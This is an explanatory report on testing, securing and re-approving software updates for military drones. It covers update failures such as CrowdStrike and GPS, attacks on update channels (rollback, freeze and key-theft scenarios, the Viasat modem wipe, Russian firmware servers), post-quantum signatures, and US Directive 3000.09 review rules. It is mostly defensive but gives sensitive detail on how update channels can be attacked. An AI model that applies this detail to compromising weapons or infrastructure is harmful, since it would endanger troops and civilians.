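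Later research suggests that users may not notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises one study in which people often kept trusting a system after an update reduced its performance, and another in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. Drone pilots have more training and more at stake than online workers, so the effects may differ in size. But a pilot who receives 26 versions a year has little time to learn the weaknesses of each, and a short note on what has changed would probably help.

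### The CrowdStrike failure

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for attacks on computers. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns for Falcon to look for. The files contain data and no code, much like an aircraft's mission data file.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused a worldwide failure. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On 19 July a new pattern had a specific criterion in that field instead. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows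 crashed. The file crashed over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

Several checks had missed the fault:

- The tool that builds Falcon did not compare the number of fields with the number of values.
- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field.
- The program that checked new files assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
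- CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of pattern with one example, but did not run each later pattern through Falcon before release.

Several earlier files of this type had worked on customers' computers. Even another 299 files working without error would have given no evidence about the fault if they had all used the wildcard.

By 29 July about 99% of the computers running Falcon were back online. CrowdStrike made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It also began testing every new pattern, releasing patterns in stages, and letting customers choose when to receive them. In the simple model, h is the harm from a bad update, and it was very large for the July update because so many machines received it at once. A similar fault in a data file sent to a whole fleet of drones could ground them all on the same day.

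### Military updates that caused failures

An update can disable a weapon whose own software has not changed. On 11 January 2010 the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control GPS satellites. Some military receivers could not process the new message format and lost the signal. CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS* reports that this affected 8,000 to 10,000 of the more than 800,000 receivers in military use.

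SpaceNews, citing an Air Force contract notice, reported that at least 86 weapon systems had receivers of the affected type. According to the notice, the Army had suspended the use of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, because a round with bad data could fall on friendly troops or civilians. The problem also grounded the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone. The Air Force told reporters that it had grounded no weapon already in use, which is hard to reconcile with the notice unless the Air Force did not count suspended shells. Some units could not tell whether they had the faulty receivers, because the receivers were inside other equipment.

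The Air Force had tested the new software on other receivers, but its testers had no samples of the type that failed, according to Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010). That type made up about 1% of military receivers, so testers choosing at random would have needed about 299 receivers for a 95% chance of including one. Testing one of each model would have been much more efficient. Even that might not have been enough, since the manufacturer said it had tested its receivers beforehand and found no problem.

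In September 2017, a minor GPS update disrupted several thousand receivers, and the Air Force withdrew it. Most of the affected receivers belonged to emergency services in Japan and Korea, according to RNT Foundation's *Thousands Fail After Air Force GPS Change* (2017).

The F-35 programme planned to release new software every six months, which was faster than it could make the updates work. DOT&E judged the schedule unachievable and found that attempting it had delayed new capabilities. New versions often destabilised functions that had worked in earlier ones. In October 2020 the aircraft had 871 open deficiencies, though many were older than the six-monthly plan. In February 2024 testers stopped testing what was meant to be the last version for jets with the older computers, because it was unstable and had other faults.

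Software for the F-35's newer computers was due in April 2023. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets for a year because of problems with the software, then accepted them with a "truncated" version. The programme could not fix the old software and develop the new at the same time. Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reports that the upgrade was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025 and that no new combat capability arrived that year. Some of this delay came from new hardware, so it does not show that frequent updates alone were to blame.

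### When old test results go out of date

An army cannot avoid these problems just by keeping the version it has tested. The 299 flights show how that version performs under test conditions, which the enemy can change. The Mavics that had flown for six months before Huliaipole had a good record, but that record was little help in predicting how they would do against jammers.

Kapusta and colleagues call for periodic re-testing, partly because new conditions can change a system's performance even if its software stays the same. US rules also require new tests after some changes.

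How much testing an update needs depends partly on how badly the old version now performs. If a new jammer stops half of the old drones, five failure-free flights of the new version against that jammer are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better. An army that insisted on 299 flights first would lose many drones while it waited.

Five flights give almost no information about rare faults, however. To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 flights, testers need 2,995 flights without such a mistake. Some safety results also remain valid when the enemy adapts. If tests have shown that a drone's warhead does not arm while the crew is handling it, a new Russian jammer is unlikely to change that, but a faulty update could.

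## Security of the channels that deliver updates

Testing an update is useful only if drones receive the same file that engineers tested. An enemy who replaced the file in transit could crash the drones, or make them broadcast their crews' positions, without building a jammer. Frequent updates make this harder to prevent, because more people, servers and laptops need regular access to the drones' software.

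### From the developer to the drone

When an army releases new radio firmware, programmers write the source code, and a build server turns it into a file that a drone can run. Someone signs the file, a distribution server stores it, a laptop or radio link carries it to the drone, and the drone checks it.

An attacker who can alter the source code can plant a fault that the army will then build, sign and send out. To prevent this, a second programmer should review each change, and a permanent record should show who made it. Military versions of programs such as ELRS and Betaflight need extra care because they include code that outsiders wrote. An enemy can also steal source code to learn what frequencies a radio can use and when its failsafe acts, or destroy it to delay the next release. In July 2025 two Ukrainian hacker groups claimed to have accessed and destroyed terabytes of technical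 data at Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, according to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier*. An offline backup would protect against the destruction but not the theft.

Someone who controls the build server can add malicious code without changing the source code, so no reviewer will see it. One protection is to build the same source on two separately managed servers and compare the results bit by bit. This works only if the programmers have removed harmless differences between builds, such as the time of the build.

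The signing key is the most valuable target, because whoever has it can make any file look genuine. An army can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files but never reveals the key. An intruder on the attached computer might still get the module to sign a bad file, so whoever approves a release should check that the file is the one the testers used.

If the drones check signatures, an intruder on the distribution server cannot alter a file unnoticed. The intruder can still delete files, offer old ones or shut the server down. Copies on several servers help against deletion and shutdown.

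Field laptops are exposed because they travel to the front and connect to many drones. If only the laptop checks signatures, malware on it can install anything on the drones, so each drone should check them too. When updates are sent by radio, the enemy can try to intercept them or transmit its own. Signatures let the drone reject forged updates, and encryption stops the enemy from reading a new frequency table before the drones use it.

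### Code signing and secure boot

To sign a file, a program first calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It then uses the hash and a private key, which the army keeps secret, to produce the signature. The drone calculates the hash of the file it has received and uses the matching public key, which it stores, to check that the signature fits that hash. Because the public key can only check signatures, an enemy who reads it out of a captured drone still cannot sign an update.

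Secure boot repeats the check each time a device starts. The chip first runs a small program stored in permanent memory. This program uses a stored public key to check the next program before running it. That next program checks the firmware, and the firmware can check the vision model and data files. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a spare copy. These checks catch a file that somebody wrote to the memory with a cable, bypassing the update process.

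These checks cover only the files the army signs. If it signs the firmware but not the vision model, an enemy could replace the model without being detected by the checks. A signature also shows only who approved a file, so a faulty update will pass if the army signed it.

Hobby-grade flight controllers usually accept any firmware loaded through the USB port. This makes tampering easy, but Ukrainian workshops also depend on it to adapt drones for the front. If a manufacturer turned on secure boot and kept the only signing key, a workshop could no longer change the firmware when the Russians began jamming a new frequency. The army could instead hold the key and let workshops sign their own changes, but each workshop would then have signing credentials worth stealing.

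### Why a valid signature is not enough

Suppose version 50 of a drone's firmware has a flaw that lets the enemy forge a command to stop the motors, and version 51 fixes it. Version 50 still has a valid signature, so an enemy who controls the distribution server could offer it again, and a drone that checked only the signature would install it. Engineers call this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the enemy hides new versions by continuing to present old files as the latest.

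The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for update systems that can resist attacks and limit the damage from a stolen key. It adds signed lists that a device uses to check which files are current. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles, each of which signs a different list with an expiry date. The lists also have version numbers, and a device refuses any list older than one it has already seen.

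Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes how a quorum, or minimum number, of root keys is used to authorise the signers for the other roles. The table shows how an army might divide the roles, using numbers of keys invented for illustration.

| Role | What it signs | Keys in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that count for each role | Any 3 of 5, all offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Any 2 of 3, all offline |
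| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets list | 1, on a separate machine |
| Timestamp | A short notice showing which snapshot is the latest | 1, on the distribution server |

If the enemy breaks into the distribution server and steals the timestamp key, it still cannot get the drones to accept its own firmware. The drones reject any file whose hash is not on the targets list, and a new list would need signatures from two keys that the enemy does not have. The drones also reject last month's lists, which approved version 50, because they have already received lists with higher version numbers.

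With this one key, the enemy can only keep confirming the current snapshot as the latest, which hides version 52. This works only until the snapshot expires, so if that takes 14 days, the enemy can delay the update by up to 14 days. In the simple model, if both sides normally take 14 days to respond, a 14-day delay raises exposure from 50% to 67%. This loss is much smaller than the loss from malicious firmware.

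An enemy that stole one targets key instead would have one of the two signatures it needs. Once the army discovered the theft, three root key holders could sign a new list that replaced the stolen key. An enemy with both the snapshot and timestamp keys could hide updates for longer, until the targets list expired. It could also attempt what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, which sets a version number so high that later genuine lists look old. To recover, the root key holders would replace the affected keys and the drones would discard their stored version numbers.

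With the right arrangement, requiring several signatures can be faster than relying on one person. Suppose each targets key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and each key holder is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that a release has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

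Requiring two signatures out of three is better than requiring one on both counts. The calculation assumes that thefts are independent, which would be wrong if all three officers kept their keys in the same building or used signing devices with the same flaw.

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. Its threat model covers attackers who want to read updates, block them, interfere with a vehicle's computers or take control of them. An image repository lists every approved file and relies on keys that stay offline, while an online director repository specifies which files each vehicle should install. A computer that makes the full check installs a file only if both repositories list it, so an attacker who steals the director's key cannot introduce new software.

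Uptane would suit drones that need different frequencies in different sectors. A director could send one frequency table to drones near Pokrovsk and another to those near Huliaipole, once the people with the offline keys had approved both. Vehicles that use Uptane also report which software versions they are running, so an army would have a record of what was installed on each drone. The smallest computers may make only a reduced check, which protects them less if someone steals the director's keys.

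These designs protect a device only if programmers implement them correctly. Cybersecurity Help describes a version of TUF, written in the Go programming language, that did not check properly for rollbacks. An attacker could therefore make devices install older software, which is one of the attacks TUF is designed to prevent.

### What war adds

Expiry dates work best for devices that are online every day. Sigstore calls them by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat is more serious in war, since the enemy already tries to cut radio links. But a drone may spend weeks in a dugout without a connection, and all its lists may expire in that time.

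An expired list should stop a drone from installing updates that depend on it, but not from flying. Otherwise, the enemy could ground the fleet by cutting its connections. The army has to choose how long lists remain valid. A limit of 60 days would suit isolated units, but would let an enemy with the right keys hide an update for up to that long. A reasonable compromise would be a short limit on the laptops that visit a headquarters and a longer one on the drones.

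The drone also needs the correct date. Many cheap flight controllers have no clock that keeps running without power, and an enemy can fake the time in satellite signals. If the enemy sets the drone's clock back, an expired list looks valid again. The drone could instead take the time from a signed message on the laptop, and reject any time earlier than the last one it accepted.

Crews sometimes carry updates on memory sticks. If a stick holds the signed lists along with the firmware, the drone can make its usual checks without a connection. The stick cannot show whether a newer version came out after someone filled it, so the crew still depends on the expiry date or word from headquarters. A stick can also carry malware to any laptop it is plugged into, so workshops should use separate laptops for updates and keep them off the internet.

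Captured drones are a bigger problem if they hold secret keys. A drone may need one to decrypt updates or prove its identity to a server. If the whole fleet shares that key, the enemy needs to extract it from only one wreck. Some designs check updates with a shared secret key instead of a public key, because this takes less computing power. An enemy who extracted that key could forge updates for every drone. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to one drone, and the server can stop accepting that key once the crew reports the drone lost. Laptops can be captured too, so each also needs its own key that the server can reject, and none should ever hold keys that can sign a release.

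Returning to an older version conflicts most directly with rollback protection. The developers of the modified Russian ELRS firmware knew which version still worked best in each area, and it was not always the newest. A drone may also fly badly on a new version, and its crew will want the old one back before the next mission.

TUF allows a return to an older version because a device checks the version numbers of the signed lists, not of the software. The signers can publish a newer list that approves an older file. For crews without a connection, one list could approve versions 51, 52 and 53 and leave out version 50 because of its flaw. A crew could then switch versions immediately, without asking anyone. An enemy with a captured laptop could do the same, so the army must be willing to let its drones run any version on the list.

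Secure boot often has its own counter inside the chip, which sets the oldest firmware version the drone will accept. The army cannot lower this counter, so it should raise it only to block a version with a serious flaw, and only after the replacement has flown successfully. Otherwise a bad update could leave a drone with no working version that it will accept. If the only firmware that still works against Russian jamming has a serious flaw, the commander has to choose between the risk of jamming and the risk from the flaw.

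### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe that used KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia, which has repeatedly denied that it carries out offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

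Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got in through a badly configured VPN, a gateway for remote access. They moved through the management network and sent legitimate commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in the modems' memory. Viasat found no tampering with its firmware and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing software.

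Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, gave a somewhat different account in 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send malware that wiped the modems. He said the attack knocked 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline. Both accounts could be right if the attackers used the server to run a program on the modems without going through the normal firmware process, but Viasat has not publicly explained the difference.

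Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), an independent study of two of the modems, makes this explanation plausible. It found that the modems checked firmware signatures only in some configurations, and that another function could install programs without a signature. It did not claim that the attackers had used either weakness.

On any of these accounts, signing the firmware would not have been enough, because the management network could change the modems' memory in other ways. A drone manufacturer should therefore require the same approval for a remote command that can erase memory as for an update. A limit on how fast commands can spread would also help. Viasat saw large numbers of modems drop out within about 45 minutes. If the network had allowed commands to only 1,000 modems an hour, its staff might have stopped the attack after the first thousand. The limit would have to be on a separate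 system so that an intruder on the management server could not remove it.

A contractor, Skylogic, ran this part of the network for Viasat. Valentino reports in the magazine Aerospace America that, according to security researchers, such arrangements make consistent protection harder to enforce, and one point of entry should never have given access to the whole network. Armies face much the same problem, because drone updates can involve a manufacturer, a volunteer group, a brigade workshop and a cloud provider.

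Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often the quickest way to reconnect customers. An army whose drones failed on the first day of an offensive would find it much harder to replace them.

### Attacks on Russian drone firmware servers

In July 2025 a Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, reported an attack on the servers that distribute its "1001" firmware. The firmware removes the manufacturer's limits on DJI quadcopters, such as no-fly zones, and stops the drones from broadcasting their identity. Shakirov gives the fullest account in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*.

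The group did not let the public download the firmware. It supplied more than 400 service centres with laptops, which it called terminals, that apparently received new versions from a central server. This helped keep the firmware away from Ukraine and civilians, but also made every centre depend on the same server. The attackers broke in, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The group told the centres to stop using the terminals in case the attackers still had access.

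The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the group said the firmware itself was unharmed and called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low". The group later said it had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Nobody outside the group has confirmed this, and it had good reason to reassure its users. But the attackers revealed the attack by displaying a message, which they would probably have avoided if they had wanted drones to keep installing altered firmware.

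Shakirov estimates from the group's own figures that the centres were converting 500 to 560 drones a day. If those figures are right, a ten-day pause would have delayed more than 5,000 drones, although some crews could have used other firmware. Drones that already had the firmware could presumably keep flying. The group claimed 250,000 conversions by the end of May 2025, which outsiders cannot verify.

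The attack may have been disruptive mainly because it made the group distrust its own laptops. If the drones had checked signatures made with a key kept away from the server, the centres could have wiped the terminals and resumed installing a known version sooner. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the group had such a check.

A similar attack in February 2024 hit COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Shakirov reports that users could not update their controllers through its servers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic. Ukraine's military intelligence agency and a volunteer hacker group both took credit. Kyiv Post, probably describing the same operation, relayed a Ukrainian claim that the Russians had lost access to their drones altogether, but Shakirov's account does not support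 this.

No comparable attack on a drone update network has become public in 2026, which may mean only that the victims have kept quiet.

### Signatures on equipment that lasts for decades

Most signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key that every device carries, so an enemy with one could sign its own firmware without stealing the key. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved several methods, including ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

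On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which one of its models had found. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack needs far more computation than earlier attacks on NIST's standards, which were already impractical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will ever become a practical threat.

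NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. The lattice results are therefore no reason for an army to keep RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography on a new weapon.

A separate set of discoveries could be more urgent. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement does not seem to cover these discoveries, and relays unconfirmed reports that they concern a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Many devices use that curve to check firmware, so if the reports are right, some update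 channels may already be weaker than their owners think.

How long a signature scheme must stay secure depends on how long the device that relies on it will be in service. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but a forged signature is useful only while some device still trusts the key. An FPV drone that will fly next month needs a signature scheme that stays secure for a month, while a missile-defence radar bought in 2026 and kept for 25 years needs one that stays secure until 2051, or a way to replace it.

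Replacing a signature scheme is difficult because a device uses the old scheme to decide whether to accept the new one. The army has to make the switch while the old scheme is still secure, because once it is broken, an enemy could send its own replacement key. If the old key is in a chip's permanent memory, no update can change it. The National Security Agency, which sets cryptographic rules for US military and classified systems, warned that firmware signatures and the hardware that checks them may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and advised buyers to deal with this before purchase (NSA, 2026).

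From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for federal agencies to finish the change, while Coker (2026), *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives 2031. NIST's October transition report discourages RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), *NIST IR 8547 Final*. These dates may move earlier because, according to Soghoian, NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable.

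Post-quantum signatures are larger than elliptic-curve ones. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627. The difference hardly matters for a firmware file of several hundred kilobytes, but the small program that starts a device also needs room for a larger public key and the code to use it. The NSA therefore tells buyers to leave spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping a system secure and running.

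A device can also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an enemy has to break both. CIRG encourages such combinations. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security relies only on a hash function, not on lattices or elliptic curves. Some hash-based schemes allow only a limited number of signatures per key and become unsafe if the signer uses the same one-time part of the key twice, so an army that releases updates every fortnight would have to keep count of the signatures it has made.

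A variety of signature schemes is useful because new ones can fail suddenly. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model recovered working signing keys for two test examples of HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. HAWK was only a candidate standard, so no equipment in use was affected. A weapon that had adopted HAWK early and stored the key in permanent memory would have needed new hardware.

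*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists the NSA's recommended steps for equipment already in service, which include identifying systems that nobody can upgrade, monitoring them for weak cryptography, and replacing hardware where necessary. Until an army can replace such a system, it could turn off remote updates and install new software only by cable in a guarded workshop. This would keep most attackers away from the update channel, but every update would have to wait until the equipment came back from the front or a technician reached it.

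## When a changed weapon must be tested and reviewed again under US rules

An update that engineers have tested and correctly signed may still need official permission before American forces can use it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish three checks on an American weapon. Testers establish what it can do and where it fails. Lawyers decide whether forces could use it lawfully, a review that US policy has required since 1974. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials in a senior review. An update can make any of these checks necessary again.

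Most of the rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. No new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide.

### What triggers a new senior review

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must go through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before formal development, which usually begins after a preliminary design review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

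A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, called this clause "particularly consequential". He noted that the new text makes clear that modified weapons need new approval and gives guidance on which modifications count.

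The mention of countermeasures could cause trouble for an army that updates its weapons often, because many of the updates will respond to something new the enemy has done. The clause applies only to modified weapons, so it can be easier to keep a weapon that the enemy has learned to beat than to fix it. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, for example, retraining the weapon to ignore it may require a new senior review. The clause does not require one if the army leaves the weapon unchanged, although commanders must still use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

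Whether a changed weapon must be tested and reviewed again depends a lot on how broadly officials worded the original approval. An approval to attack armoured vehicles despite jamming and decoys would cover more later versions than an approval to attack one model of tank despite the jammers known in 2026. The approvals are not public.

The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice it makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. A Pentagon working group can advise, but only if the service asks. The directive requires a written record when officials decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but not when they decide that an earlier approval still covers an update. A service in a hurry could therefore treat a large change as a small one and leave little record of its reasons.

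### Weapons that need no senior review

Most drones flown in Ukraine would not need senior review if American forces used them. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, and these include most FPV drones with a vision lock. A drone that the pilot steers by hand all the way to the target probably falls outside the directive entirely, as manually guided munitions do.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them and can stop an attack. They must target equipment, not people, and be used to defend either uncrewed vehicles or, against sudden or massed attacks, bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too. War on the Rocks explains that base and ship defences have existed for decades and that other reviews are enough to keep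 them safe. An American Patriot battery guarding a base would usually qualify, so new software to deal with manoeuvring missiles would need tests but not a senior review.

An update can also end a weapon's exemption from senior review. If American engineers added a second mode that let a drone with a vision lock find its own targets, the drone would become an autonomous weapon and need that review, even if pilots rarely used the new mode.

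The drone would remain semi-autonomous only if the operator selected an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Telling it in advance what type of target to attack would not be enough, because a model of tank is not a specific group under the directive's definitions. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Any one of four officials can now request a waiver, whereas the directive's 2012 version, according to Scharre, required three officials to request it together. The waiver covers the senior review and the conditions for passing it, but not the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers, which gives legislators a chance to object, though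 perhaps not before the weapon is in use.

### Tests after an update

The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers should use simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible.

They also have to look for new operating states. An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking, and each new or revised state needs its own tests. If an update changes which state can follow which, for example by letting a drone go from tracking to attacking without waiting for the pilot, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational tests.

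The directive does not specify how much testing is appropriate, so an engineer could not use it to choose between five flights and 299. The required check is also narrower than a search for every negative flip, because a retrained model can start to miss some tanks without any safety feature getting worse. If the model starts to mistake ambulances for tanks, a separate rule requires the weapon's owner to watch for changes that call for more tests to prevent unintended attacks.

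The directive also requires that engineers be able to change weapons quickly. Tests of a system that uses AI must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, senior officials must verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But the directive does not define "rapidly", and it sets no deadline for reviewing the correction. A manufacturer could prove that it can retrain a model in two days and then wait months for permission to install the retrained version.

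The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sets the standards for testing changes to fielded weapons and for collecting data on how they perform. In 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The smaller office will probably examine fewer updates or take longer over each one, but the effect is hard to tell because there are no public figures on how many it examines.

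Lawyers must also review intended modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not specify how large a modification must be to require review, and it refers to other Pentagon rules for the procedure.

### Three updates compared

Suppose American forces have a semi-autonomous attack drone and an autonomous one that senior officials have approved to attack armoured vehicles. The table shows what the 2023 directive seems to require for three updates.

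| Update | Senior review for the semi-autonomous drone | Senior review for the autonomous drone | Tests for either drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequency table | No | Probably not | Yes, mainly of the radio and failsafe |
| Vision model retrained on the same targets | No | Unclear | Yes, and the amount is a matter of judgement |
| Vision model with an added class of target | No, if the operator still selects each target | Yes, if the new class is outside the approved scope | Yes, including tests on the old classes |

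A new frequency table does not change how the autonomous drone selects targets. Although the change responds to a countermeasure, any sensible reviewer approving the weapon would have assumed that the enemy would jam the radio. Testers can directly check the main safety question, which is whether the operator can still stop an attack using the new frequency.

Retraining on the same targets is the hardest case because the directive does not define "algorithms". If the word means the model's design and training method, retraining leaves the algorithm unchanged and alters only the numbers inside the model. If it means whatever turns a picture into a decision to attack, every retrained model is a new algorithm.

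On either reading, someone has to decide whether the difference is substantial. Retraining can introduce many new mistakes without changing average accuracy, so an official who looked only at the average might call the change trivial, while one who compared results on individual pictures might not. The decision also depends on the reason for retraining, because adding pictures of snow may change the intended environment, and adding pictures of a new decoy may change the expected countermeasures.

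The directive is clearest about adding a class of target, because it names "intended target sets" as grounds for a new review. A new type of armoured vehicle might still fit within the old approval, but pickup trucks almost certainly would not, since civilians drive them too. A drone retrained to target pickups would need one review before formal development and another before fielding. The timing of the first is unclear, because a two-week retraining has no preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development.

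Online learning fits these rules badly. If every change needs tests, a drone that adjusts its target recognition every few seconds would replace each version before testers could finish with it. Officials could perhaps treat the learning rule as the algorithm to be approved and limit what it may change, but the directive does not explain how.

### Allen's objection

In 2022, while the Pentagon was still revising the 2012 directive, Gregory Allen of the research institute CSIS wrote *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He pointed out that engineers have to retrain a model when its surroundings change, or it may perform worse. If each retraining required the whole senior review again, a process that was already formidable could become "an insurmountable one". An autonomous drone updated every fortnight would then need 52 senior reviews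 a year, two for each of 26 versions, and each would need approval from three top officials. Allen proposed that the officials instead approve the process for making and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review.

Allen noted that no Pentagon organisation had tried to pass the senior review in almost ten years, and took this as evidence of how demanding it was. But the same article suggests that misunderstanding may also have been a reason. Some officers, including a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, wrongly believed that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise every attack, so they may not have sought approval for weapons they thought were forbidden.

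The 2023 directive only partly addressed Allen's objection. A retrained weapon does not need a new senior review if it stays within the scope of its approval, and officials can define that scope broadly. But Allen had asked the Pentagon to define how the review would handle retraining, and the directive does not, so a cautious official could still send every retrained model back for review.

According to Breaking Defense, experts thought the new procedure's working group and flowchart had turned a vague process into one that people could use. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

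### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months, so even an annual review might be too slow.

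The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as it works under the 2023 text and listed revising the rules among the remedies under debate. It is therefore unknown whether the clause on modified weapons will become looser, stricter or simply clearer.

NSPM-11 gives only general hints about retesting. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Standard methods could speed up approval of updates, because a military service would know in advance what evidence it needed.

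The memorandum also restricts updates from manufacturers. The government must ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. An American company could still send new software straight to front-line units, as some makers do in Ukraine, but it would need approval for any material change. NSPM-11 does not define "materially", so it leaves much the same uncertainty about retraining as the directive.

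Some researchers want the update to the US rules to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the current definitions because people disagree about what they mean. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Updates to that software could then require senior review even if the drones stayed the same.

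That proposal could clash with the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which set a goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. The goal concerns general-purpose commercial models, and the directive covers only weapons. But if the Pentagon used such a model to select targets, and the rules treated the targeting software as a weapon, replacing the model could count as a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms. Senior officials might then have less than 30 days to complete two reviews.

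### Other rules that favour speed

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It describes software testing as a continuous activity, "not final gates", and tells managers to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Operational testers must accept validated results from automated tests if the tests are realistic enough.

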